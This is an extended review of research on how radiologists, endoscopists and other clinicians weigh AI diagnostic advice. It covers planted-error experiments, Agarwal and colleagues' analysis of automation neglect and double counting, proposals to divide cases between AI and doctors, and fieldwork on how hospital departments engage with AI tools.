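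| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses judged correctly | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought accuracy almost back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed more conditions that the patient had and diagnosed fewer that the patient did not have. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but the 35% relative increase in missed treatments was. For example, a patient with pneumonia would be more likely to go without antibiotics if the AI system withheld its score.

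Users of CAD had treated an unmarked mammogram as a sign of health, and the clinicians may likewise have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent. The check of their understanding should have prevented this, but Jabbour and colleagues concede that it may not have worked for everyone. They offer two other explanations. The conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and may have abandoned a sound first impression for slower reasoning that worked less well.

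Clinicians with less training relied more on the scores. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 among physicians, although the study was too small to test this difference properly.

The experiment gave withholding an advantage because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and hid mainly those. A real auditor can't identify the wrong predictions with certainty, so it would let some through and hide more of the right ones.

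### How far such tests resemble practice

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make a criticism that applies to most of these experiments. They argue that researchers evaluating clinical AI concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance because these are easy to measure when a person and a machine answer the same question. In hospitals, the two often don't answer the same question. A tool may deliver an alert at the bedside or sort a queue of patients, and a doctor may follow only part of a recommendation. Wrong advice could even help if it leads the doctor to order a test or see the patient again sooner. Clinicians also use AI in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, such as showing an AI explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

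The experiments are also unrealistic in more ordinary ways. In the Milan experiment, half of the women had cancer, and the AI system was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate. Clinicians who answer an online survey can't order another test, and nobody is harmed if they are wrong.

Pesapane's team accepts much of this. They present the experiment as a demonstration that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that the effect can be changed, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening. Sánchez takes the same view of Dratsch's figures. Such an estimate would also need to account for how often the AI is wrong. If radiologists followed 36% of wrong recommendations and a deployed system were wrong in 5% of cases, they would follow wrong advice in just under 2% of all cases. It is unclear whether the 36% figure would hold in a clinic, where higher stakes might make radiologists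 more careful but rarer errors might make them less so.

The effect also seems to occur when the AI's errors are real rather than invented. Taib's readers did much worse on cancers that a commercial system had missed, and Rosbach's pathologists moved towards the mistakes of a working system. Both studies were still experiments, so their artificial surroundings may have influenced the results.

The objection is strongest when people use such tests to judge whether a tool is worth having, because an experiment that concentrates on wrong advice cannot measure the total benefit of a system that is usually right. Pesapane notes that a week after Taib's study appeared, the same journal published one in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists, a finding compatible with Taib's. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in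 *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that AI sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not, often for unclear reasons. Sivaraman and colleagues think that some of this confusion comes from comparing tools with different roles as if they were the same. They want to keep measures of reliance but use them in tests that include more of the clinician's actual work.

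More realistic tests may not make AI look safer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, recorded both the BI-RADS category that residents (doctors in specialist training) chose and the care they would give next. Wrong AI risk estimates had no statistically significant effect on the categories but significantly worsened the decisions about care, so a test that recorded only the category would have missed the harm. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the right category, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate.

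## When 227 radiologists gave AI too little weight

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether clinicians rely on AI too much overall, because someone who follows some wrong advice may also reject a lot of right advice. Measuring overall reliance requires a working AI system that makes its own mistakes, and an estimate of how much each prediction should have changed the clinician's mind. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The paper first circulated in 2023 and tested an AI system from 2019, so the system's accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. The paper is more useful for its account of how radiologists combine an AI prediction with what they see themselves.

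### Four versions of a case

In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of former Stanford patients. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI system's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions: X-ray only, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and X-ray with both.

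The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list. The radiologists knew this and had studied 50 example predictions before they started. For each finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This is enough to measure the average effect of AI, but not how AI changes one radiologist's opinion of one patient. To measure that, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The two-week gap seems to have kept AI predictions from influencing later sessions, because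 the Vietnamese radiologists moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Most findings on a chest X-ray can't be checked against a definitive test that every patient receives. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to assess every patient using the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

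### Accurate predictions, no average gain

The AI system had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI system's shrank by 18.3%. But they came no closer to the specialists' standard and took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the standard by 4.0%.

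On average, the gains and losses from AI roughly cancel. AI helped radiologists when its predicted probability of a finding was close to zero and hurt them when it was in the middle of the range. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about their effect. AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

Someone who used evidence perfectly would not become less accurate on average by getting more of it, since they could ignore useless evidence. The losses must therefore come from how the radiologists combined the AI system's evidence with their own.

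### Combining two opinions of one image

Agarwal and colleagues describe this process with an equation that the economist David Grether developed for studying how people revise their beliefs:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s^A,s^H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s^A,s^H)} = b\cdot\log\frac{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=1,\tilde{s})}{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=0,\tilde{s})} + d\cdot\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s^H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s^H)}$$

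Here *ω* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, *s*ᴬ is the AI system's prediction, and *s*ᴴ is everything the radiologist knows without it. The left side is the radiologist's belief after seeing the prediction, expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The middle term is the strength of the AI system's evidence, where *s̃* is whatever the radiologist takes into account when judging that strength. The last term is the log-odds that the radiologist's own evidence supports. The weights on the AI system's evidence and the radiologist's own are *b* and *d*, respectively.

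A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and sets *s̃* equal to *s*ᴴ. In other words, this person asks how much the prediction adds to what they already know. The equation allows for two errors:

- **Automation neglect** means giving the AI system's evidence less weight than one's own (*b* < *d*).
- **Signal dependence neglect** means leaving *s̃* empty, so that the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence although both opinions come from the same X-ray.

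Signal dependence neglect usually leads to double counting. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a finding is present. The radiologist reads the X-ray as evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the AI system's prediction, taken by itself, is evidence of 9 to 1. If the two were independent, the odds would multiply to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But the radiologist has already seen much of what the AI system detected. If the prediction adds only 3 to 1 beyond that, the correct odds are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

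Suppose the radiologist double counts but also gives the AI system's evidence half its weight (*b* = 0.5). Halving a number's logarithm is the same as taking the number's square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. The radiologist multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 9 to 1, which is the right answer because the two errors cancel.

They won't usually cancel so neatly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists had a weight of 0.26 on the AI system's evidence and 0.88 on their own, and that they treated the two as independent. With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at

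$$3^{0.88}\times 9^{0.26}\approx 4.7$$

to 1, or 82%, which is too low. If the AI system had added nothing new, the right answer would have been 3 to 1, and the same 4.7 to 1 would have been too high.

The example also shows why simply telling radiologists to trust AI more could backfire. Someone who halves the weight and double counts gets the right answer because the two errors cancel. If training corrects only the underweighting, the double counting remains and the answer becomes 27 to 1.

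### How double counting makes AI harmful

A radiologist who underweights AI but understands what it adds moves in the right direction and stops too soon. Suppose that this radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the odds of a finding are better than even, and stands at 1 to 2 before seeing the prediction. The AI system adds new evidence of 3 to 1. The odds should rise to 1.5 to 1, which calls for follow-up. With half the weight, they rise only to about 0.87 to 1, so the radiologist does nothing. The advice is wasted, but the decision is no worse than it would have been without AI. If the new evidence is 9 to 1, even the half-weighted odds pass the threshold, and follow-up is the right decision. Underweighting alone never causes a change of decision that a perfect reasoner would not also make. (Strictly, this requires full weight on one's own evidence, and the estimate of 0.88 is only close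 to that.)

Double counting removes this protection. Suppose the same radiologist, again starting at odds of 1 to 2, sees a prediction that looks like evidence of 4 to 1 but adds only 1.5 to 1. The right odds are 0.75 to 1, so the patient does not need follow-up. If the radiologist counts the full 4 to 1, they arrive at 2 to 1 and order an unnecessary follow-up that they would not have ordered without AI.

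Treating the AI system's prediction as independent evidence can even move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an airspace opacity. A radiologist notices a hazy patch and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI system gives 30%. The AI system examined the same patch, so if it normally gives real opacities of this kind a much higher figure, 30% is a reason to go below 60%. A radiologist with the estimated weights who treats the prediction as independent goes up to about 64% instead, because 30% is twice the usual rate and, by itself, looks like evidence for an opacity.

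The radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average with AI than without it, whereas perfect reasoners would have lowered theirs. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what someone who ignored the overlap would do, and compared the radiologists' errors with and without AI. They measured error as the distance from the specialists' standard, in percentage points.

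| A reader who ignores the overlap would move | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| The right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to an increase of about 0.2 points. A large gain in a quarter of the readings and small losses in the rest are enough to explain why an accurate system made no difference on average.

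Fear of lawsuits could also explain why the radiologists raised their probabilities, since they might accept an AI warning but refuse to dismiss a finding because of AI. It would not explain why they also lowered their probabilities when the AI system rated a finding as very unlikely, which was where AI helped.

### How firm the estimates are

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Radiologists' probabilities do not always match how often a finding is present, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting each radiologist's unaided probabilities into the actual frequencies. The weights were then nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI system's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own, so the low weight of 0.26 in the original analysis may partly reflect how radiologists use a probability slider. The model with signal dependence neglect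 still fitted better than the alternatives, although all of them fitted much worse than before.

The AI system's lead over the radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. It beat 78% of them when the standard was the judgment of the five specialists. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI system ranked between the 43rd and 48th percentile. Either standard can be wrong, though the specialists have more expertise, and a consensus of ordinary radiologists may repeat their shared mistakes. But if the AI system was about as good as a typical participant, the radiologists had less to gain from it than if it was better than 78% of them. AI brought no average improvement under either standard.

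### Which radiologists gain

Across the main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. In 2024, Yu and colleagues studied 140 of the same radiologists and found no reliable predictors of this benefit. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve.

Radiologists who were less accurate without AI seemed at first to gain more from it. This was mostly regression to the mean, which had also complicated the comparison of weaker and stronger CAD readers. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, the relationship between them was no longer statistically significant.

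Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and a similar precaution against regression to the mean. Martin also measured calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those with lower accuracy gained more from AI, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap gained more, by 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation of calibration.

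These effects are small, but so was the total benefit, with average accuracy over the 15 findings Martin analysed at 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Neither association was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that probably resembles Yu's sample. Martin also co-wrote the earlier paper that proposed this explanation, so an independent test would be useful. Still, it makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice. A department that gives AI only to junior staff, assuming they need it most, would be choosing by experience, which did not predict the benefit.

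### Right advice rejected and wrong advice accepted

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed the answers of 22 endoscopists who judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without AI. In this condition, the lining of the lower gullet changes and can develop early cancer, which is easy to overlook. Tissue samples had established the right answer for each video, so under-reliance and over-reliance can be counted in the same people.

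Roser and colleagues break down 1,034 answers that the endoscopists gave with AI by their answers without it. The AI system was right in 880 cases (85%). In 165 cases (16% of all answers), the endoscopist disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong. In 154 of those, the endoscopist had also been wrong without AI.

The most informative cases are those in which the advice contradicted the endoscopist's unaided answer:

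| | Switched to the AI answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, endoscopist wrong (240) | 86 (36%) | 154 (64%) |
| AI wrong, endoscopist right (70) | 20 (29%) | 50 (71%) |

The endoscopists switched slightly more often when the AI system was right (36%) than when it was wrong (29%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. They seem to have given advice that contradicted them about the same modest weight whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI system was right in more than three quarters of these disagreements, they kept a wrong answer much more often than they abandoned a right one.

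In interviews, the endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI system, except to say that it "did not feel right". That feeling may reflect tacit knowledge, and in 50 cases they were right to keep their own answer, but they kept a wrong answer three times as often.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have led to about 16% more correct answers. This overstates the gain, because endoscopists who always followed the AI system would also have given wrong answers in the 55 cases where they were right and it was wrong. On these figures, their accuracy would have risen from 74% to 85%, or about 11 percentage points. The endoscopists improved from 69% without AI to 74% with it, but they still did worse than the AI system alone.

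### Low average weight, large individual errors

These results seem to conflict with the planted-error experiments, in which even Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did badly when the AI suggested the wrong category. The conflict comes partly from different definitions. Agarwal and colleagues say that radiologists show automation bias only if they give AI more weight than their own evidence across all cases. Researchers who plant errors look only at cases where the advice is wrong, so giving it any weight does harm.

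A very wrong AI prediction can still shift a radiologist's judgment a long way, even if the radiologist gives it little weight. In the data from the 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that when the AI system's probability was off by more than 80 points on a 100-point scale, the radiologists' error increased by an average of 17 points. They moved only about a fifth of the way towards the wrong prediction, but 17 points can turn a correct "unlikely" into an unnecessary scan. Such predictions were rare (371 readings), so they had little effect on the overall average.

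The weight radiologists give to AI may also change as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the introduction of an AI system for suspected pulmonary embolism at a large American academic health system, where 389 radiologists interpreted more than 100,000 scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off, although some radiologists still rejected about half.

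Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had stopped checking them carefully. They have no independent diagnosis for each scan, and the software's interface also improved over the period. But the change is a reason not to assume that 227 radiologists who were cautious in a short experiment would stay cautious over years in a hospital. If they came to rely on the AI more while still treating its assessment as independent of their own, double counting would do more damage.

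### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists cannot combine AI predictions with their own judgement well, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI system's prediction determined who decides each case: the AI system alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, counting errors and the radiologist's time (about $10 per patient). They estimated from the radiologists' own follow-up decisions that a false alarm is about half as costly as a missed finding.

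For airspace opacity, having a radiologist work with AI was seldom the best choice. AI helped radiologists when its prediction was close to zero, but in those cases the AI system did even better alone and took none of their time. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, radiologists did better without seeing it. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI system should decide nearly every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without AI. Perfect reasoners would work with AI in many more cases, so the combination does poorly because of how people use the predictions.

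Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in a theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They model a person who always treats AI advice as independent evidence. The best arrangement depends on overlap, the share of the AI system's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, the person benefits from advice despite this error. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI system does harm and a stronger one helps. When overlap is high, assistance is never the best option, and as AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI system alone.

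In the model, a more capable AI system that draws on the same sources has about the same overlap with the human. Better image analysis alone would therefore not make AI a good partner for a radiologist looking at the same image. The AI system would help more if it contributed something the radiologist did not have, such as relevant details from a long medical record.

Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, developed the idea of a division of labour with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a 2025 editorial. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they propose three arrangements:

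- AI does the early work, such as collecting the clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol call the first two "AI-first" and "doctor-first", but these differ from AI-first and AI-second reading, in which the doctor and the AI answer the same question. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their argument that merging the doctor's and the AI's work can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias, and that giving them separate tasks avoids this. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that allocating cases was "the most promising approach".

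Giving AI and radiologists separate tasks does not prevent every kind of over-reliance. If AI collects the clinical context and leaves out a previous cancer, the radiologist may never learn of it, and the omission is harder to notice than a wrong mark on an image. The proposal still needs testing in clinics, because Agarwal's calculation combines readings from an experiment and does not describe a department that worked this way. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Testing with real patients has gone furthest in breast screening, for example in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study.

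### What radiologists lose when they see fewer cases

One objection to dividing cases between AI and radiologists is that the AI system would decide without information that a clinician has. Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy in Agarwal's experiment, and CheXpert didn't use it. Radiologists lacked the history in half of their readings, so radiologists in a hospital, who usually have it, might do somewhat better than those in the experiment. This weakens the case for letting AI decide, but mainly where its prediction is uncertain, and the calculation already gives most of those cases to radiologists. A newer AI system that uses the history as well as the image would weaken the objection further.

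A more serious problem is that Agarwal and colleagues allocate findings one at a time, whereas a radiologist reads a whole X-ray. The AI system may assign a very low probability to airspace opacity in a patient who has a broken rib. If a radiologist has to look for the fracture anyway, the hospital saves little time, and the radiologist can hardly avoid seeing the lungs. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their approach suits cases where the treating doctor has one clear question.

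Allocation could also change how radiologists read the cases left to them. In the experiment, they read without AI and did not know whether the AI's prediction was uncertain. In a hospital, they would know that a case had reached them because the prediction was uncertain. They may misread this cue by assuming that nothing is wrong, as clinicians perhaps did in Jabbour's experiment when a prediction was withheld, or by expecting disease in every difficult case. Agarwal and colleagues leave this question to future work.

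This arrangement could help maintain radiologists' skills or weaken them. They would read the uncertain cases without help, which should preserve their unaided judgement better than constant assistance. But they would see far fewer of the healthy X-rays from which readers learn what normal looks like. Trainees would suffer most, since they have yet to learn this. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre could have AI go first overnight and the doctor go first when teaching residents. Roser and colleagues note a lack of long-term data on how AI affects endoscopists' training and performance, and the short colonoscopy studies are too few and too inconsistent to make up for it.

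A hospital could reduce both problems by sending radiologists a random sample of the cases that the AI system would otherwise decide, unlabelled and mixed in with the rest. If radiologists handle 51 of every 100 cases, a one-in-ten sample of the other 49 adds about five readings, or a tenth more work. Radiologists would keep seeing ordinary X-rays and could no longer assume that every case was difficult. Their answers would also let the hospital regularly check the AI system's confident decisions, which nobody else would review.

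## Radiology departments that could not question their AI tools

The radiologists in Agarwal's study used an unfamiliar AI system for a few sessions, on patients whose care did not depend on their answers. Radiologists who use a tool at work have longer to learn what it gets wrong, but they also have to sign the report. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists worked with AI under these conditions at a large American teaching hospital, given the pseudonym Urbanside.

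The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments, starting in January 2019. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. Many of the radiologists taught trainees while they worked, so they explained much of their reasoning aloud. All three departments used neural-network tools that had good published results but gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the output.

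| | Chest | Breast | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on CT scans | Find and judge abnormalities on mammograms | Estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray |
| Tool's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over areas it classified as malignant | An age in years and months, already filled in on the report |
| Usual response to a conflicting result | Investigate it, then accept or reject it | Glance at it and dismiss it | Look at the X-ray again and keep their own answer |

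In each department, the tool's output differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed. Radiologists could not ask the tool for its reasons, as they could with a colleague, so they had to guess. At first the conflicting results made them less certain.

### Checking a mark without knowing the reason for it

The chest radiologists resolved the conflict by doing extra work, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". For example, if the software circles a white spot that the radiologist had taken for normal tissue, the radiologist zooms in and scrolls through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continues, as a blood vessel would, or ends abruptly, as a nodule would. Changing the contrast helps show how dense the spot is, and an earlier scan shows whether it has grown.

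This gives the radiologist separate grounds for deciding whether the software was right to circle the spot, but it doesn't reveal why the software did so. In one case the tool marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not reported. After examining each, the radiologist rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another radiologist recognised two unexpected marks as parts of the ribcage that can resemble nodules. When a technical fault made the tool unavailable, a third radiologist messaged and telephoned the technician, worked on another case while waiting, and reluctantly finished the report without it.

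The breast radiologists could also zoom in, compare earlier images and read the patient's records, but a mark rarely prompted them to. They each read more than 100 patients' images a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient, and years of false marks had convinced them that checking was a waste of time. Chest radiologists worried mainly about overlooking a nodule and had fairly clear criteria for judging one they had found. The breast radiologists' main difficulty was deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and the marks did little to help. A shape drawn around an abnormality showed that the software had classified it as malignant, but gave them nothing to weigh against its size, edges and history.

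In the paediatric department, the radiologists had little to check the tool's estimates against. They estimated bone age by comparing the X-ray with a printed atlas of standard images, one for each year of age. In one case, a radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. The radiologist went back to the same X-ray and atlas, found nothing new, and kept the original estimate. The months in the tool's estimates caused further confusion because the radiologists had no image of what an age such as 11 years and 8 months should look like.

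An explanation might have helped the radiologists, who gave most weight to the finger bones. Two of them argued about whether the tool was using the wrist, and a map of the areas that influenced its estimate could have settled that. The tool's developers had shown that such maps were possible, but Urbanside had not installed them. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should always let clinicians see how it reached a recommendation so they can engage with it critically. The chest radiologists engaged critically without any explanation because they could test a mark against other evidence, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study had heatmaps and still followed biased predictions. When a tool marks a place on a scan, being able to check the mark may matter more than knowing why the tool made it.

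Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things influence whether radiologists do this extra work: how far the tool can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. These are plausible, but they compared only three departments, which differed in all these respects and others. For example, the bone-age tool was new in 2018, while the other two departments had used theirs for years.

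### How much the tools changed diagnoses

The contrast between the departments was probably less sharp than the 2022 paper suggests. An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), covers about half as many cases. It groups the chest radiologists with the breast radiologists and reports that both briefly reconsidered their opinions but rarely changed a diagnosis in any important way. Either the additional cases changed the findings or Lebovitz came to interpret the same behaviour differently. Neither paper gives the number of times the chest radiologists changed their minds.

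The earlier paper reports that radiologists corrected the tool's bone age estimate in more than 68% of cases. The corrections ranged from one month to two and a half years, so some were little more than rounding. The tool also influenced the radiologists who corrected its estimates. One read an X-ray as "13 years and 4 months", which is more precise than the atlas supports. When asked about it, the radiologist said, "I guess I've been doing that since the AI started doing it." Other paediatric radiologists refused to report months at all.

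Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest department's approach "engaged augmentation". They argue that the other two departments came close to automation, because people there accepted or ignored the AI's results without relating them to their own judgement. That description fits someone who accepts every result, but a breast radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark is doing almost the opposite, since she is reading unaided and spending extra time on clicks.

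The study also cannot show which department was right. The researchers had no later diagnoses to check the decisions against, and the chest radiologists' greater confidence is poor evidence of accuracy. One said that if neither the radiologist nor the tool found a nodule, "I now feel very comfortable saying there's no lung nodules." That confidence is justified only if the two tend to miss different nodules. The breast radiologists may also have lost something by ignoring their tool. In one case, a radiologist requested more images of an area the tool had left unmarked, and a colleague who read them judged it benign. Taking the missing mark into account might have spared the patient the extra tests, but in another case it might have led the radiologist to miss a cancer.

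### Recorded answers and know-how

Managers at the same hospital, most of them also practising radiologists, had more time to question AI tools because they were deciding which ones to adopt. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 of these managers for 11 months as they assessed five tools. All five had impressive published results, such as an AUC of 0.989 for the bone-age tool, but disappointed the managers in pilot tests at the hospital. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included half the scalp in its outline.

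The managers began to ask what the published figures measured. Developers train and test such tools on images with recorded answers, known as ground-truth labels. When experts supply these labels, as they often do, an AUC measures how well the tool reproduces the experts' answers. Lebovitz and colleagues call these answers "know-what" and contrast them with "know-how", the practical routines experts use to reach an answer they can defend, such as comparing images, looking up a patient's history and consulting a colleague. They argue that a tool trained on the answers does not learn these routines, and that a high score hides how uncertain the answers were.

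The clearest example concerns a mammography tool that had outperformed radiologists by 0.11 in AUC in a published comparison. A manager discovered that those radiologists had not seen the women's earlier mammograms, which radiologists at Urbanside considered it malpractice to read without. The developers had withheld the earlier images on purpose so that people and software would judge the same ones. This made the comparison fair in one sense, but it kept the radiologists from using one of their most important routines, so the result could not show that the tool would outperform them at work.

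Lebovitz and colleagues present this as a flaw in how experts produced the labels. But their own summary lists biopsy results as the ground truth for this tool, and biopsies or a year of follow-up for a second breast tool. A biopsy can establish that a lump is cancer whether or not anyone looked at an earlier mammogram. For these two tools, the missing know-how made the human benchmark too low but did not make the labels wrong. The argument about labels is stronger for bone age and brain tumour outlines, where no test can settle a disagreement between experts.

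In the hospital's own pilots, the managers tested the mammography tool against the opinion of one radiologist and the bone-age tool against the average of two. When a tool did badly, they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or just disagreed with the radiologists. One manager said of the profession's bone-age readings, "I have no idea how good we are." Three of the five tools went forward anyway. The brain-tumour tool was one of them, because the existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that the managers thought almost anything would improve on it.

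The measured benefit of an AI tool can depend on the labels used to judge it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without a deliberately imperfect AI system. Judged by the labels in a public database, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays themselves and decided that 23 of the 50 were too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit was also not significant when all the uncertain X-rays were counted as healthy, or all as diseased.

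The new labels are not clearly better. Before the three doctors discussed the cases, their ratings on the five-point scale matched only slightly more often than chance would predict. The decisions also came from students with no medical training, so they can't show how clinicians rely on AI. But the same decisions made the AI system look useful under one set of labels and doubtful under another, and every rate of over-reliance or under-reliance depends on such labels. The title of Högberg's interview study with developers, *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, suggests that they are aware of the problem.

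### What the tools in France were not given

Labels can also omit things that a radiologist saw and understood. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024) reports on fieldwork in French hospitals and cancer screening centres in 2019 and 2020. One radiologist said that an old calcification in a 75-year-old's lung did not belong in the report because it would change nothing. Another left out some tiny nodules for fear that the referring doctor would order needless tests. A developer who used these reports as labels would record both scans as free of such findings. This is a real risk, because developers had tested one of the tools in the study partly against radiologists' reports on 100,000 chest X-rays.

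Anichini and colleagues interviewed or observed 17 doctors, some of whom used that chest X-ray tool or a mammogram tool. Both tools received images and little else. On one chest X-ray, the software found cavities in the lung and suggested tuberculosis. The resident agreed that tuberculosis can cause such cavities but ruled it out because of the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes about pneumonia. Another X-ray showed unusually large lungs. The software classified the image as normal, and so did the resident, but only after considering whether the patient had breathing problems or was simply tall and thin.

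The mammography tool often gave scars from earlier breast surgery a suspicion score of 9 or 10 out of 10. Radiologists who knew about the surgery could dismiss these scores. They also considered the patient's age, family history and earlier mammograms, and felt whether a lump was soft or hard. One radiologist described ordering an MRI scan because "there is something that doesn't match", without always being able to say what.

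Another radiologist, in France, sometimes wanted an extra image because of a minor asymmetry, but dropped such hunches if the tool had marked nothing. The radiologist called the worry "very subjective", while the tool's output seemed objective. At Urbanside, a breast radiologist said that a missing mark could never be a reason to cancel a biopsy. An extra image is a much smaller step than a biopsy, but the French radiologist was setting aside the kind of judgement that is hardest to defend in words because of the tool's output. It is unknown whether this caused missed cancers or only saved women from unnecessary tests. The evidence comes from video interviews, so nobody observed these decisions being made.

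### Skipping the screen

In a Danish breast screening service, some radiologists protected their own judgement by avoiding the AI's marks. The anthropologist Perle Møhl spent five months there soon after the service introduced AI, and describes the work in University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists*. The marks appeared most clearly on the last screen of the workflow. A few radiologists said they ignored the marks, and Møhl saw them skip that screen. Others, including some of the most experienced, found the marks distracting. Like the British readers who made up reasons for the marks of older software, they looked for patterns in what the system missed or got wrong. They also began to measure their own skill against the system's, which took time they did not have.

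Residents in France had a similar worry about the chest X-ray tool, which showed a green or red verdict as soon as they opened an image. Some looked away or closed the window until they had finished their own reading. One explained that after seeing "abnormal", they would look for the abnormality instead of doing their usual systematic search.

Møhl gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how common skipping was or whether those who skipped read more accurately. The AI system still had some influence on them, because it had already sorted the mammograms by risk, and low-risk cases went to one senior radiologist instead of the usual two.

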